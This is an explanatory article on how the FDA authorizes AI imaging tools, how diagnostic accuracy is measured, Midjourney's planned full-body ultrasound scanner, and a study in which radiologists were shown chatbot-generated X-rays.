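# Medical claims for generative-AI imaging tools, and why regulators require clearance before they are marketed for diagnosis

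## How an imaging tool gets permission to be marketed for diagnosis

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from large amounts of text, images or other data and produces similar new material. In medical imaging, developers use it to create images that look like X-rays or other scans, to clean up or reconstruct images from real scanners, and to describe in writing what a scan shows. A tool can produce realistic images and fluent text even if it cannot tell a sick person from a healthy one.

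In the United States, a company that wants to market an imaging tool for diagnosis usually needs permission first from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including software. Authorization, the general term for this permission, comes in several forms. The evidence a company must submit depends on what the tool is for and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

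### Three kinds of generative tool

The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers, distinguishes generative models from the AI already used in medical devices. The older models outline an organ on a scan, sort images into categories or predict a risk, and their results are generally reproducible. Developers build generative models mainly to create new data resembling their training data, and may design them to vary their answers to the same question.

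Most generative-AI imaging tools use diffusion models or large language models. *Generative AI and Foundation Models in Medical Image* (Oda, 2026) surveys the medical uses of both. A diffusion model makes images. It is trained to remove random noise from pictures, and it makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. A large language model makes text one fragment at a time by computing which fragments are likely to come next. A version that also takes images as input is called a vision-language model. Neither process checks the output against the patient's body, so both kinds of model can produce hallucinations, meaning content that the input does not support, such as a tumor that the patient does not have.

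Some tools make an image from a written prompt, or from noise alone. Because this synthetic image does not come from scanning a patient, it cannot support a diagnosis of anyone, however lifelike it is. It may still be useful indirectly, for instance as extra training material for a program that looks for tumors. The maker of that program would have to show that it finds tumors in the scans of real patients, and the realism of the training images would not count as evidence.

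Other tools start from a real patient's data. A computed tomography (CT) scanner measures how much X-ray energy passes through the body along many lines, and software reconstructs an image from those measurements. AI can help with the reconstruction or alter the finished image. In June 2026 the company Subtle Medical announced FDA clearance for software that reduces noise in CT images and is meant to make faint features easier to see (Imaging Technology News, *Subtle Medical Gets FDA Clearance for CT Image Enhancement Software*, 2026). In October the company MRI2CT announced clearance for software that produces three-dimensional views of the lower spine's bones from an ordinary magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan (Imaging Technology News, *MRI2CT Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Imaging Platform*, 2026). Whether such a product counts as generative depends on the model it uses.

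The maker of a tool meant to support diagnosis has to show that its images accurately represent the patient's anatomy. A small, faint tumor can look much like noise, so a program that removes noise may also remove the tumor. A program that has learned what healthy tissue usually looks like may fill a gap with healthy tissue. Testers can check for these errors by scanning a phantom, an object whose contents they know exactly. They can also have radiologists read the same patients' scans with and without the processing, then compare the findings. For bone views computed from a spinal MRI, the obvious check is a CT scan of the same spine.

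Other tools describe scans in words. A vision-language model can answer a question about an X-ray or draft the whole report that a radiologist would otherwise dictate. The maker has to show that the statements are true of the patient and that the text leaves out nothing important. This is harder to score than a yes-or-no test because a report on one chest X-ray makes or implies claims about the lungs, the heart, the ribs and any tubes or wires in view, and a tool may be good at some of these and poor at others. The FDA paper adds that a small change in the wording of a request can change the answer, and no developer can test every wording.

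### Measuring whether a test works

Testers need a trusted answer for each patient, called the reference standard, before they can score a tool. It may be a biopsy, an expert panel's verdict, or a record of what happened to the patient over the following year. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Neither figure means much alone, since a test that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

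Patients usually want to know how likely they are to be ill if the test flags them. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease. It depends on both the test and how common the disease is among the people who take it. Suppose 100,000 people have a scan for a disease that 0.5% of them have, and the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
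|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 9,950 | 10,400 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 89,550 | 89,600 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The test finds 450 of the 500 sick people, but it also gives false positives for 9,950 people, or 10% of the 99,500 who are healthy. The positive predictive value is 450 divided by 10,400, or about 4.3%, so roughly 22 of every 23 people with a positive result are healthy. If 20% of the people tested had the disease, about 69% of positive results would be correct. A company that tested its tool only on hospital patients with symptoms would therefore know little about how often a positive result would be correct among mostly healthy customers.

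Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is a poor way to judge a test when the disease is rare. The test in the example is 90% accurate, but a test that flagged nobody would be 99.5% accurate while missing every case.

The accuracy of real tools also depends on which patients are scanned. In *Medical Imaging*, a slide presentation to a National Academies workshop in April 2026, the radiologist Adam Flanders reported the everyday performance of a program that flags bleeding inside the skull: 82.2% sensitivity, 97.6% specificity and 96.6% accuracy. These figures imply that about 6 or 7% of the scans showed a bleed and that around 70% of the alarms were correct. Sensitivity varied widely and was lowest for some of the bleeds that a tired radiologist might most want help finding. It was 95% for bleeds larger than 10 millimeters, 74.8% for smaller ones, and 45.5% for bleeds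 that were no longer fresh but not yet old.

The reference standard can also mislead. If doctors biopsy only the people the test flagged, nobody discovers the disease it missed, and its sensitivity looks higher than it is. A sound study needs some way to check whether unflagged people have the disease, such as a second test or a long follow-up.

The measures so far concern the tool alone, but most imaging software works alongside a clinician, and a program that performs well by itself may not improve the clinician's decisions. A reader study tests the clinician and tool together. Clinicians interpret a fixed set of images, often once with the tool and once without, and researchers compare both sets of readings with the reference standard. Results for the tool alone can differ from results for clinicians using it. Flanders cited a 2023 study by Rothenberg and colleagues of software that moves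 scans with a suspected blood clot in the lung to the front of the queue. Radiologists using it were no more accurate and no faster at reporting, although patients with clots waited about five minutes less.

In *Narrow vs Generative AI*, a presentation to the FDA's advisory committee, Keith Dreyer estimated that testing software by itself costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months, while a reader study costs millions and takes years. Dreyer, a radiologist who leads data science at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, linked this difference to what companies choose to sell. By his count, only 13% of about 900 AI imaging devices were diagnostic, and the rest did triage or other work short of diagnosis.

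### Intended use

A company needs to submit this evidence only if its product is legally a medical device. Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article that is, among other criteria, "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease", or in its treatment or prevention. Because the definition depends on intended use, the same image generator could be a teaching aid when a company sells it to medical schools and a device when the company sells it to radiologists for filling in missing parts of patients' scans.

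The legal term for that purpose is "intended use," which, according to the FDA paper, means the objective intent of those legally responsible for the product's labeling. Their statements, the product's design, and the circumstances in which they distribute it can all show that intent. A company's advertisements may therefore make its product a medical device even if the terms of service describe it as entertainment.

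Dreyer's presentation compares two kinds of software that may produce identical text. Software that drafts a report from the scan itself is a medical device because it interprets the scan, while software that transcribes a radiologist's dictation is not, because the radiologist has already interpreted the scan.

Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a medical device, including programs for hospital administration and programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products that do meet the definition, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. It focuses on software that analyzes an individual patient's data and gives a clinician specific output for diagnosis or treatment, or gives a diagnosis directly to the patient. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September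 2026 that general chatbots fall outside the FDA's review, though many people ask them about their health.

Generative models are hard to fit into this scheme because a company may not be able to keep its product within its declared use. The FDA paper gives the example of a program that summarizes a conversation between a doctor and a patient. If the model hallucinates, the summary may contain a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned, and software intended as an office aid would then be performing the function of a medical device. In another example, an app tells users whether the medical literature reports an interaction between a herb and a drug. The FDA would generally leave such an app alone, but a generative version that its maker did not control well enough might recommend a different combination as treatment.

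Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Many products are built on a foundation model, a large model that one company trains on broad data and others adapt to particular tasks. The foundation model usually has no medical purpose, so it is not a medical device. The company that builds a diagnostic product on it is responsible for the product's safety, but may be unable to find out what data the model was trained on or when the supplier changes it.

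### Classes and routes to the market

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 created three classes of device, based on how much control each type needs to be reasonably safe and effective. Class I covers the simplest devices, such as elastic bandages and tongue depressors. Their makers must follow general controls, which include registering with the FDA, reporting injuries and running a quality system. According to an older FDA page on checking a device's status, 47% of devices were in this class, and 95% of those were exempt. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, and the FDA can add special controls for a given type, such as a particular test or warning label. Class III covers the highest-risk devices, such as mechanical heart valves.

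Most AI products fall in Class II, the middle risk class. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 devices for 2024, all of them Class II. Software does not physically injure patients directly, and a clinician usually reviews its output before it affects their care.

Most Class II devices reach the market by 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Act. The maker picks a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. The two must have the same intended use. If they also use the same technology, comparing their specifications and doing some laboratory testing may be enough. If the technology differs, the maker has to show that the differences raise no new kinds of question about safety and effectiveness, and supply data showing that the new device performs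 at least as well. For imaging software, the data may range from measurements of image quality to a full reader study, depending on what the maker claims.

A new type of device has no predicate. If its risk is low to moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request, and the FDA judges the device on its own merits. The maker needs evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks and that general and special controls can limit those risks. A grant creates a new category with its own controls, and the device can serve as a predicate, so competitors can compare their devices with it rather than repeat the first maker's expensive work. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants to AI devices had created categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices through 510(k).

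Class III devices generally need premarket approval (PMA). The maker must provide enough valid scientific evidence, which in practice usually includes clinical studies, to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. The maker cannot get approval just by showing that the device resembles an older product.

The remaining possibility is that a device is 510(k)-exempt, which means its maker may sell it without premarket review but must still follow the general controls. The exemption covers a type of device within stated limits, and it no longer applies if the maker gives the product a different intended use or a fundamentally different technology. A company can therefore lawfully sell exempt hardware, such as the full-body ultrasound scanner from the image-generation company Midjourney, and still need authorization before it claims that the hardware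 finds disease.

A generative tool may not qualify for the 510(k) route. The FDA told its advisers in 2024 that even if a generative device had the same intended use as an older, non-generative one, the uncertainty in its output would likely raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The device would then not count as substantially equivalent, and its maker would have to use the De Novo or PMA route. The agency also said it might want applications to include the settings that control how much the output varies, the instructions built into the product, the data and methods behind the foundation model, and how much control the user has. It expected its existing methods for testing detection and diagnosis software to remain useful for some generative devices, with extra evidence, but thought that products that accept any question and answer in free text might need new performance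 measures.

### "Cleared", "approved" and "registered"

"Cleared", "approved" and "granted" describe three different FDA decisions. "FDA-cleared" means that the agency found a device substantially equivalent to a predicate. For a device, "FDA-approved" means that it passed premarket approval. A successful De Novo request is granted, which is neither clearance nor approval. The law firm Goodwin (2022) points out that under a long-standing regulation, 21 C.F.R. § 807.97, a company that presents a cleared device as approved misbrands it, which violates federal law.

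Owners of most businesses that make or distribute devices for the US market must register with the FDA each year and list their products, but being "FDA-registered" is not evidence that a product works. The FDA warns consumers that being listed in its registration database does not mean a device is approved, cleared or authorized, and that the agency does not issue registration certificates. Sellers nonetheless display official-looking certificates, some with the FDA logo. Using one to imply that the agency has reviewed a device is misbranding. In its guide *Is It Really 'FDA Approved'?*, the FDA adds that registration does not mean a company may legally sell the product.

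Anyone can check a claim by looking up the device or its maker in the FDA's public databases. The record has to be for the specific product and use, since a company may hold clearance for one function and advertise another.

### Why review comes before sale

Review before sale costs money and delays products that might help people, so it needs a justification. Diagnostic tests are what economists would call credence goods, meaning the buyer cannot judge their quality even after using them. Buyers are therefore less able to learn which tests are bad and stop buying them, as they do in most markets.

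In the worked example, the test did not flag 89,600 people, and 50 of them are ill. Those 50 get the same reassuring result as the healthy people in that group and may leave the same good reviews. A slow-growing cancer might not cause symptoms for years, and by then few patients would trace the delay to one scan or be able to prove the connection. The worthless test that flags nobody would do almost as well in customer reviews, since 99.5% of its customers are healthy. It would also get fewer complaints, because it raises no false alarms.

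Patients cannot read the scans themselves. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that limited expertise can keep them from recognizing a tool's errors, which may be a reason for tighter controls on products aimed at them. Most clinicians are not much better able to catch these errors. A family doctor who orders a scan, for example, relies on someone else's report of it. A tool's errors can mislead even specialists. In slides for the same National Academies workshop, the radiologist Judy Gichoya cited a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which inexperienced radiologists' performance dropped from 80% to 20% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A doctor's review offers some protection, but it cannot replace knowing how often the tool is wrong.

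Sellers, meanwhile, gain from the most flattering description of their product, which can also be true. The test in the example is both "ninety percent accurate" and "wrong in 22 of 23 alarms", but a company that printed the second figure on its website would lose customers to one that printed the first. Requiring every company to submit evidence before sale, to reviewers who know which figures to ask for, removes the disadvantage of being candid.

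Dreyer, by contrast, argued in his presentation that the FDA's risk categories were keeping useful software from patients, and that companies sold more complete versions of the same products in Europe and Asia. Of 3,581 findings that AI might usefully detect across organs and types of scan, he counted authorized diagnostic products for 42, or about 1%. He proposed putting more weight on checking each tool at the hospital that uses it and on monitoring it afterwards. Monitoring is useful because a single study before sale could easily miss later drops in performance. Flanders reported, for example, that a commercial bleed detector's performance dropped rapidly after its use expanded to other hospitals.

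But monitoring depends on someone finding out whether the tool missed anything in patients it did not flag. A hospital with radiologists and follow-up records can do that, while a company selling scans or readings directly to consumers mostly cannot and has little incentive to try. So Dreyer's argument is strongest for tools that experts use under supervision and gives much less reason to drop premarket evidence for consumer products. The FDA has also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring, in a 2026 discussion paper that it describes as neither draft nor final guidance.

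Authorization means that reviewers examined evidence for a stated use, which is a lower standard than proof that patients live longer or better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three devices with studies of results such as deaths or readmissions.

### How many AI devices the FDA has authorized

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices. Alshahrani analyzed the version available in October 2026 and found 1,614 entries, with decisions dating from September 1995 to June 2026. Radiology accounted for 1,230 of them, or 76%. The agency had cleared 1,553 devices through 510(k), granted 40 De Novo requests and issued 21 premarket approvals. The 510(k) share was even higher within radiology, with 1,212 clearances, nine De Novo grants and nine premarket approvals. The number of AI devices the FDA authorized each year rose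 from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

The total overstates the number of different products because each entry is one authorization, and a new version of an old device may get a separate one. Alshahrani merged these and counted 1,195 devices. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging machines with some AI inside, rather than standalone diagnostic software. The list may also miss some devices, since the FDA said when it launched the list that it was not comprehensive.

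The FDA has authorized few, if any, generative AI devices. Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. A month earlier, MedTech Dive had reported only that most authorized AI devices do not incorporate generative AI. The FDA's list of authorized AI devices cannot be used to check whether the number is zero, because it gives each device's name, maker, date, submission number, review panel and product code, but not the type of model inside.

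The answer depends partly on how "generative" is defined. In its 2024 paper, the FDA counts a device as generative only if generative methods are integral to its output or function. In September 2026 the company DeepHealth announced clearance for software that uses a foundation model to mark suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Like older detection software, it outputs a location on an image. Using a foundation model therefore does not make a product generative under the FDA's definition, and the clearance is compatible with Jamison's count of zero.

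The FDA's breakthrough designation gives a company faster and closer contact with reviewers while it prepares its application, but does not permit it to market the device. MedTech Dive reported that Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners had received the designation for tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its report-drafting software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

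## Midjourney's full-body ultrasound scanner

A company may not need any of these permissions to sell an imaging machine if its claims about the machine are limited enough. Midjourney, a San Francisco company known for software that makes pictures from written prompts, plans to start this way with a full-body scanner it announced on June 17, 2026. The first version will only map customers' body composition (fat and muscle). Midjourney says it will seek FDA authorization for diagnostic uses later.

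### How the scanner works

The customer stands on a platform that descends into warm water through a ring of sensors. Each sensor can emit and record ultrasound, which is sound too high-pitched for people to hear. The sensors take turns sending waves through the body from every side. The waves change shape wherever the density or stiffness of the tissue changes, as it does between fat and muscle. Computers use the recordings to reconstruct an image of that cross-section of the body, and a stack of these images makes a three-dimensional map. The scanner uses no X-rays or magnets. The full-body scan leaves out the brain because the customer's head stays above the water.

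Engineers call the method ultrasound tomography, and Midjourney calls it "ultrasonic CT". Calculating the image is harder than in X-ray CT because tissue bends and scatters sound, while X-rays cross the body in nearly straight lines. The software therefore has to work out the path each sound wave took as well as the tissue it passed through.

Butterfly Network, which makes handheld ultrasound probes, supplies the scanner's chip-based sensors. According to Radiology Business' *AI lab Midjourney investing over $74M to launch whole-body ultrasound screening business*, Midjourney agreed in November 2025 to pay Butterfly up to $74 million over five years, and each prototype contains 40 Butterfly modules.

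### The claims and the prototype

In its announcement, Midjourney set a goal of 60 seconds per scan. The prototype took about 20 minutes, according to Latent Space's *Midjourney Medical*, a newsletter report from the launch event. Midjourney's *On Medical Device Development*, a blog post from the following week, gives the time as "20+ minutes".

According to figures from the event, the prototype recorded about 17 gigabytes of data a second and needed about 40 gigabytes for each slice, so each slice took about 2.4 seconds. Midjourney wants several hundred slices per scan. At the prototype's rate, 300 slices would take almost 12 minutes to record. Recording them in 60 seconds would require about 200 gigabytes a second, about 12 times that rate.

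Midjourney also wrote that its images look "a lot like today's MRIs" and that its scans are nearly a hundred times as fast. The Next Web's *Midjourney says its new full-body scanner beats an MRI* puts a full-body MRI at 60 to 90 minutes, so the speed claim is roughly right for the goal of a 60-second scan. The prototype took 20 minutes, which is 3 to 4.5 times as fast as an MRI.

The evidence on image quality was thin. About a dozen people had been scanned by the launch. Midjourney showed slices of their bodies and set a thigh scan beside an MRI. According to Latent Space, the comparison came with a warning that it was both "fair and unfair". A thigh is easy to image with ultrasound because it is mostly fat and muscle and contains no air. The company gave no sensitivity or specificity for any disease. In *Something's off with Midjourney's pivot to body scanners* (Hart, 2026), published in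 The Verge, Venkatesh Murthy, a professor of cardiology and radiology at the University of Michigan, called the company's resolution claims "clearly theoretical" and its images "decidedly low-res". Tom Calloway, who heads Midjourney's medical division, told Hart that the first scanner would not replace MRI or CT.

The published scans came from a study that an independent ethics board approved in early 2026. The study's stated purpose was to collect real images for showing the device to the public. A study like that has no reference standard to compare the scans against, so it could not have measured the scanner's accuracy even with thousands of volunteers.

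Midjourney wants more than 50,000 scanners by 2031, with a total capacity of a billion scans a month. With 50,000 machines, each would have to do 20,000 scans a month, or about 670 a day. That is one every 2 minutes and 10 seconds around the clock, including the time for customers to get in and out. At 20 minutes a scan, 50,000 machines could do at most about 108 million a month.

Midjourney's largest claim is that it is "completely possible" that enough early imaging could avoid 30% of all deaths and half of all healthcare costs. It cited no study, and HotHardware's *Midjourney Aims To Build A Full Body Scanner To Create Digital Twins* reported that nothing independent supports the figures. A scanner can prevent a death only if it finds a dangerous disease before doctors otherwise would and treatment works better at that earlier stage. Midjourney had not yet shown that its scanner could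 find any disease.

Later news about the project has been mostly financial. In November 2026, *Butterfly Network Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Hupp, 2026) reported that Butterfly's quarterly revenue from partnerships had grown by more than 1,000% in a year, to $11.1 million, mainly because of Midjourney and two newer partners. This is evidence that Midjourney is paying for the work, but not that the images have improved. Midjourney plans to finish testing a second-generation scanner in August 2027 and to open a spa in San Francisco, where customers will use it, that November.

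### Where AI comes in

The scanner measures a real body with sound and is not an image generator. Midjourney says the scans it published came from volunteers and were not AI-generated. The company had reason to be explicit. After the launch, Francis Deng, a neuroradiologist at Johns Hopkins, reminded people that Midjourney's software had once made an anatomically incorrect picture of a rat, which a scientific journal published and later retracted. Radiology Business reported that Gennaro D'Anna, a neuroradiologist in Milan, objected to companies introducing medical technology through "cinematic AI-generated marketing videos", which are separate from the scans.

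Company statements differ on how much AI the scanner uses. At the launch, Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said, "We're not even using any AI in this yet," according to The Next Web, which cited Bloomberg. But each slice in the announcement fades between the raw reconstruction and an "AI segmentation", in which software has marked the organs and tissues it recognizes. Calloway later told Hart that the company also uses AI to compress the data and to "dramatically speed up processing".

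Holz may have meant only that AI plays no part in making the underlying images, which is how Latent Space recorded the company's position. Calloway's remark is harder to interpret. He called the compression lossless, meaning that it discards nothing, so it should not affect the image. But "processing" could include reconstruction, and a model that helps reconstruct an image can add detail that the scanner never measured. *Preliminary Thoughts On The Midjourney Scanner*, a psychiatrist's essay on Astral Codex Ten, and haverin's *Midjourney's Most Ambitious Image 'Generation' Yet* both went further than the company, saying that AI turns the echoes into images.

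Segmentation can cause errors even when the underlying image is accurate. If the software labels fat as muscle, any body-composition figures the customer gets from those labels will be wrong.

### What the FDA told Midjourney

The public account of Midjourney's dealings with the FDA comes from the company, which says it sent the agency a request in February 2026 under section 513(g) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In such a request, a company describes a product and asks which class it belongs to and which rules apply. The FDA bases its answer on that description, without testing the product or assessing whether it works, and the answer is neither clearance nor approval.

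The FDA replied on June 4, 2026, about two weeks before the launch. According to Midjourney, the agency regards the scanner as a Class II device and classifies it as an impedance plethysmograph (21 CFR 870.2770). These instruments measure how strongly the body resists a weak electric current, and some use that measurement to estimate body fat. A body-composition analyzer in this category is 510(k)-exempt unless its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a medical condition. Midjourney may therefore sell body-composition scans without first giving the FDA evidence that they are accurate. AuntMinnie's *Midjourney unveils planned ultrasound scanner with help from Butterfly*, a radiology trade report, correctly noted at the launch that the FDA had not cleared the device, but an exempt device does not need clearance.

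Another regulation, 21 CFR 870.9, limits the exemption by both intended use and technology. In its blog post, Midjourney discusses only the limit on use and acknowledges that any claim beyond body composition could change the FDA's answer. The limit on technology also seems relevant, because the category is for devices that measure electrical resistance and the scanner uses sound. The FDA evidently did not consider this an obstacle, but the post does not explain why.

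Midjourney must still follow the general controls, such as registration and injury reporting. It must also label the scanner properly, give each machine a unique identifier, keep records of complaints, and report certain repairs or recalls. The company wrote that the reply "isn't a stamp of approval".

A diagnostic claim would require premarket review. To tell customers that its scans can find liver tumors, Midjourney would need evidence from people with and without liver tumors, whichever review route applied. Permission to make that claim would not cover kidney tumors. At the launch, Holz spoke of potentially thousands of diagnoses, so Midjourney would have a very large number of claims to support.

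Midjourney's publicity could also put its exemption at risk, since the FDA can infer a product's intended use from advertising. Murthy told Hart that body composition was a plausible use, but that much of the company's messaging was about cancer screening and longer life. Joseph DeVivo, Butterfly's chief executive, called the scanner "a continuous window into your health" and said that people who see a change earlier can act on it sooner. Midjourney states that it does not intend the scanner to diagnose any disease and that the other capabilities are future goals. Those goals will be harder to separate from the product once customers can buy scans at the spa, where they may see images of their own organs. Calloway told Hart that the company was being "highly intentional" about what the scanner's software shows them, but Midjourney would not give details.

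### Exempt devices and wellness products

Midjourney often describes the scanner as being for "general wellness", which is also the name of a separate FDA policy. Under that policy, set out in the guidance document *General Wellness: Policy for Low Risk Devices*, the agency does not intend to examine whether qualifying products are legally medical devices or, if they are, whether they comply with the rules for devices.

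A product has to meet two conditions. Its maker must intend it only for general wellness, which includes fitness, sleep, weight management, and healthy habits that are well known to help people with certain chronic diseases. It must also pose little risk, which excludes implants, products that pierce the skin, and technologies, such as lasers, that could injure people without regulatory controls.

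The FDA issued the current version of its general wellness guidance in January 2026. More products that use sensors on the skin to estimate measurements such as blood pressure can now qualify as wellness products, if the maker offers the readings only for wellness and does not present them as a substitute for a medical device.

Midjourney says the FDA told it that the scanner is a Class II device exempt from premarket review. The company would still have to register, report injuries and meet other device requirements. In practice, the maker of a fitness band covered by the wellness policy has to do none of this. The FDA has not checked whether either product's measurements are accurate.

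### What ultrasound can reach

Radiologists' main technical objection is that bone and air block ultrasound. The lungs are full of air and sit behind ribs, and the bowels contain gas. Scott Reeder, a radiologist at the University of Wisconsin, told Hart that the gut and pelvic organs could be hard to image without a technician to reposition the probe.

The writer haverin, who has had a lung transplant, described an ordinary heart scan that took most of an hour. The technician moved a handheld probe between the ribs a few millimeters at a time, looking for a gap. The patient had to breathe out and hold dozens of times because air in the lungs blocked the view of the heart. Midjourney's ring of sensors cannot press against the chest or slide between ribs, so its software would have to make up for this by calculation.

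Depth is another limit, because sound weakens as it travels and fat weakens it quickly. William Morrison, a radiologist at Thomas Jefferson University, told Hart that the people in Midjourney's published images were very thin and that scans of larger people would probably look worse. Calloway replied that body size is a challenge for CT and MRI too, and that Midjourney was working on it with its partners. Morrison also said bubbles, dirt and body hair would spoil the images. Calloway said a machine under the tank removes bubbles from the water.

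These limits matter most for the comparison with MRI and CT. Astral Codex Ten points out that doctors often order those scans because ultrasound cannot reach the organ they want to see. A search for cancer that has spread must include the brain and bowels. The essay mentions research suggesting that ultrasound imaging through bone is very difficult but not impossible, because enough computing power might untangle the scattered waves. It adds that nobody has done this for a real human skull.

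Bone and air are less of a problem for measuring fat and muscle, and the scanner has more support for this use. Laura Heacock, a breast radiologist at NYU Langone, expected it to be "great for body composition", though she judged that nothing Midjourney had presented outperformed modern ultrasound, CT or MRI. A low-dose X-ray test called DEXA already measures body composition for about $50, according to Astral Codex Ten, and Murthy said that some bathroom scales give similar results with slightly less accuracy. To show that its scans are better, Midjourney would have to measure the same people with its scanner and an established method. Its blog post includes a chart of a lower leg's composition over time, but the company labels the numbers as fabricated sample data.

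### SoftVue, an approved ultrasound scanner for the breast

Holz said of the scanner, "No such device has ever been built until now" (Welch, 2026, *AI Startup Midjourney Pivots to Health With Ultrasound Machine*, Bloomberg). Mark Anastasio, an imaging scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Hart that researchers had recently demonstrated whole-body prototypes using related approaches. Heacock pointed out that ultrasound tomography of a single organ is already on the market. SoftVue, made by Delphinus Medical Technologies, uses it to scan the breast.

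The woman lies face down on a table and lowers one breast through an opening into warm water. A ring 22 centimeters across, with more than 2,000 sensors, travels along the breast and records data every two millimeters. The scan takes a few minutes and captures echoes, the speed of sound through the tissue and how much sound the tissue absorbs. The breast suits this method because it fits inside the ring and has no bone or air to block the sound.

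Delphinus makes a much narrower claim for SoftVue than Midjourney makes for its future scanners. SoftVue is used alongside mammography to screen women with dense breasts, whose tissue can hide tumors on a mammogram. haverin writes that the FDA "cleared" SoftVue in October 2021, but the article's source list includes a company press release announcing FDA approval and gives the route as premarket approval, the most demanding one. According to Delphinus, adding SoftVue found up to 20% more cancers than mammography alone, with fewer false positives and unnecessary biopsies. The 20% is the best result, but the company's figures do come from tests of whether the device finds cancer in the women it is meant for. Midjourney has published nothing comparable for any organ.

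### The dispute over scanning healthy people

Even a technically excellent scanner might not benefit healthy customers. Several companies already sell whole-body MRI scans to people without symptoms for roughly $500 to $2,500. Insurers generally do not pay, because nobody has shown that scanning healthy people helps them live longer. According to Astral Codex Ten, the medical consensus is against these scans because they are more likely to produce harmful false alarms than useful findings.

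A false alarm from a full-body scan is usually caused by something that is really in the body. Cysts, polyps and fatty lumps are common in people's organs, and most never do any harm, but some look like cancer on a scan. The person may then have unnecessary scans, a biopsy or even surgery. Citing a 2026 article by Ramirez and colleagues, haverin reports that whole-body screening finds cancer in 1–2% of people without symptoms and incidental findings in up to 97% of scans.

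Midjourney has not published an error rate. If its scans wrongly flagged 1% of healthy people, a billion scans a month, the company's target, would produce about 10 million false alarms a month, since nearly everyone scanned would be healthy. Someone scanned monthly would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the errors were independent. But the same harmless cyst might be flagged every time, which would concentrate the false alarms in fewer people.

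Finding a real cancer early does not always help either. Dr. Harris, a radiologist quoted by Astral Codex Ten, argues that researchers have to test the benefit separately for each type of cancer. Some cancers would never have caused trouble, and treating them exposes the patient to harm for no benefit. Many studies support established screening programs, such as those for breast and colon cancer. Reeder worried that people might skip a mammogram or colonoscopy because they thought a Midjourney scan had already checked them.

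Defenders of the scanner reply that cheap, repeated scans would provide different information from a single expensive one. Ultrasound uses no ionizing radiation, so people could have it often. haverin calls the result a personal baseline against which a doctor could look for changes. Holz made a similar case at the launch, where he seemed especially excited about tracking changes smaller than a millimeter. A lump that has stayed the same for years is usually less worrying than one that is growing.

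Astral Codex Ten, a psychiatrist's blog, doubts that repeated scans would solve the problem, because harmless lumps also appear and grow during adult life. It compares them to pimples. If people could see their skin only through a monthly scan, they would keep finding new bumps and could not tell which was a melanoma.

A more cautious proposal is to act only on findings that are obviously dangerous. The essay gives several reasons this might fail, though it concedes that the case against it is not fully satisfying. How dangerous a lump is depends partly on the patient's age, smoking and family history, which do not appear on the scan. Many diseases cause symptoms before they look obviously dangerous on a scan. A patient who knows about a large mass will want it investigated, and a doctor who fears a lawsuit will find it hard to refuse.

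The essay's best case for Midjourney is that if millions of people had regular scans, the company could train AI on the images, and the AI might learn to separate dangerous growths from harmless ones better than radiologists can. This is partly a bet on ultrasound, since better AI might improve MRI just as much. To learn which growths were dangerous, the AI would also need data on what happened to people after their scans, so Midjourney would have to collect biopsy results and years of medical records from its spa customers.

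## Chatbot-made X-rays shown to radiologists

A chatbot can make a convincing X-ray without measuring anybody, unlike Midjourney's scanner, which records sound that has passed through a customer's body. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in March 2026, radiologists who knew that some of the X-rays they saw were fake still misjudged about one in four. The experiment tested how real the pictures look, not whether a chatbot can diagnose disease.

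### The *Radiology* experiment

Tordjman and colleagues (2026) tested 17 radiologists between April and August 2025. The radiologists worked at 12 centers in six countries and had up to 40 years of experience, according to RSNA's press release, *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). They looked at 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model available in ChatGPT, made 77 of the fakes, which showed chests, spines and limbs. RoentGen, a diffusion model that Stanford researchers built for chest X-rays, made the other 55.

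The radiologists did not know at first what the study was about. They rated the technical quality of the 77 GPT-4o images and 77 real X-rays, mixed together, and gave a diagnosis for each. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 said that some of the images were AI-generated. Blum reports in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* that 76% of them, which would be 13, had not known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays. Their diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both the fake and the real images, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM. The fakes therefore showed recognizable diseases and injuries as well as plausible anatomy.

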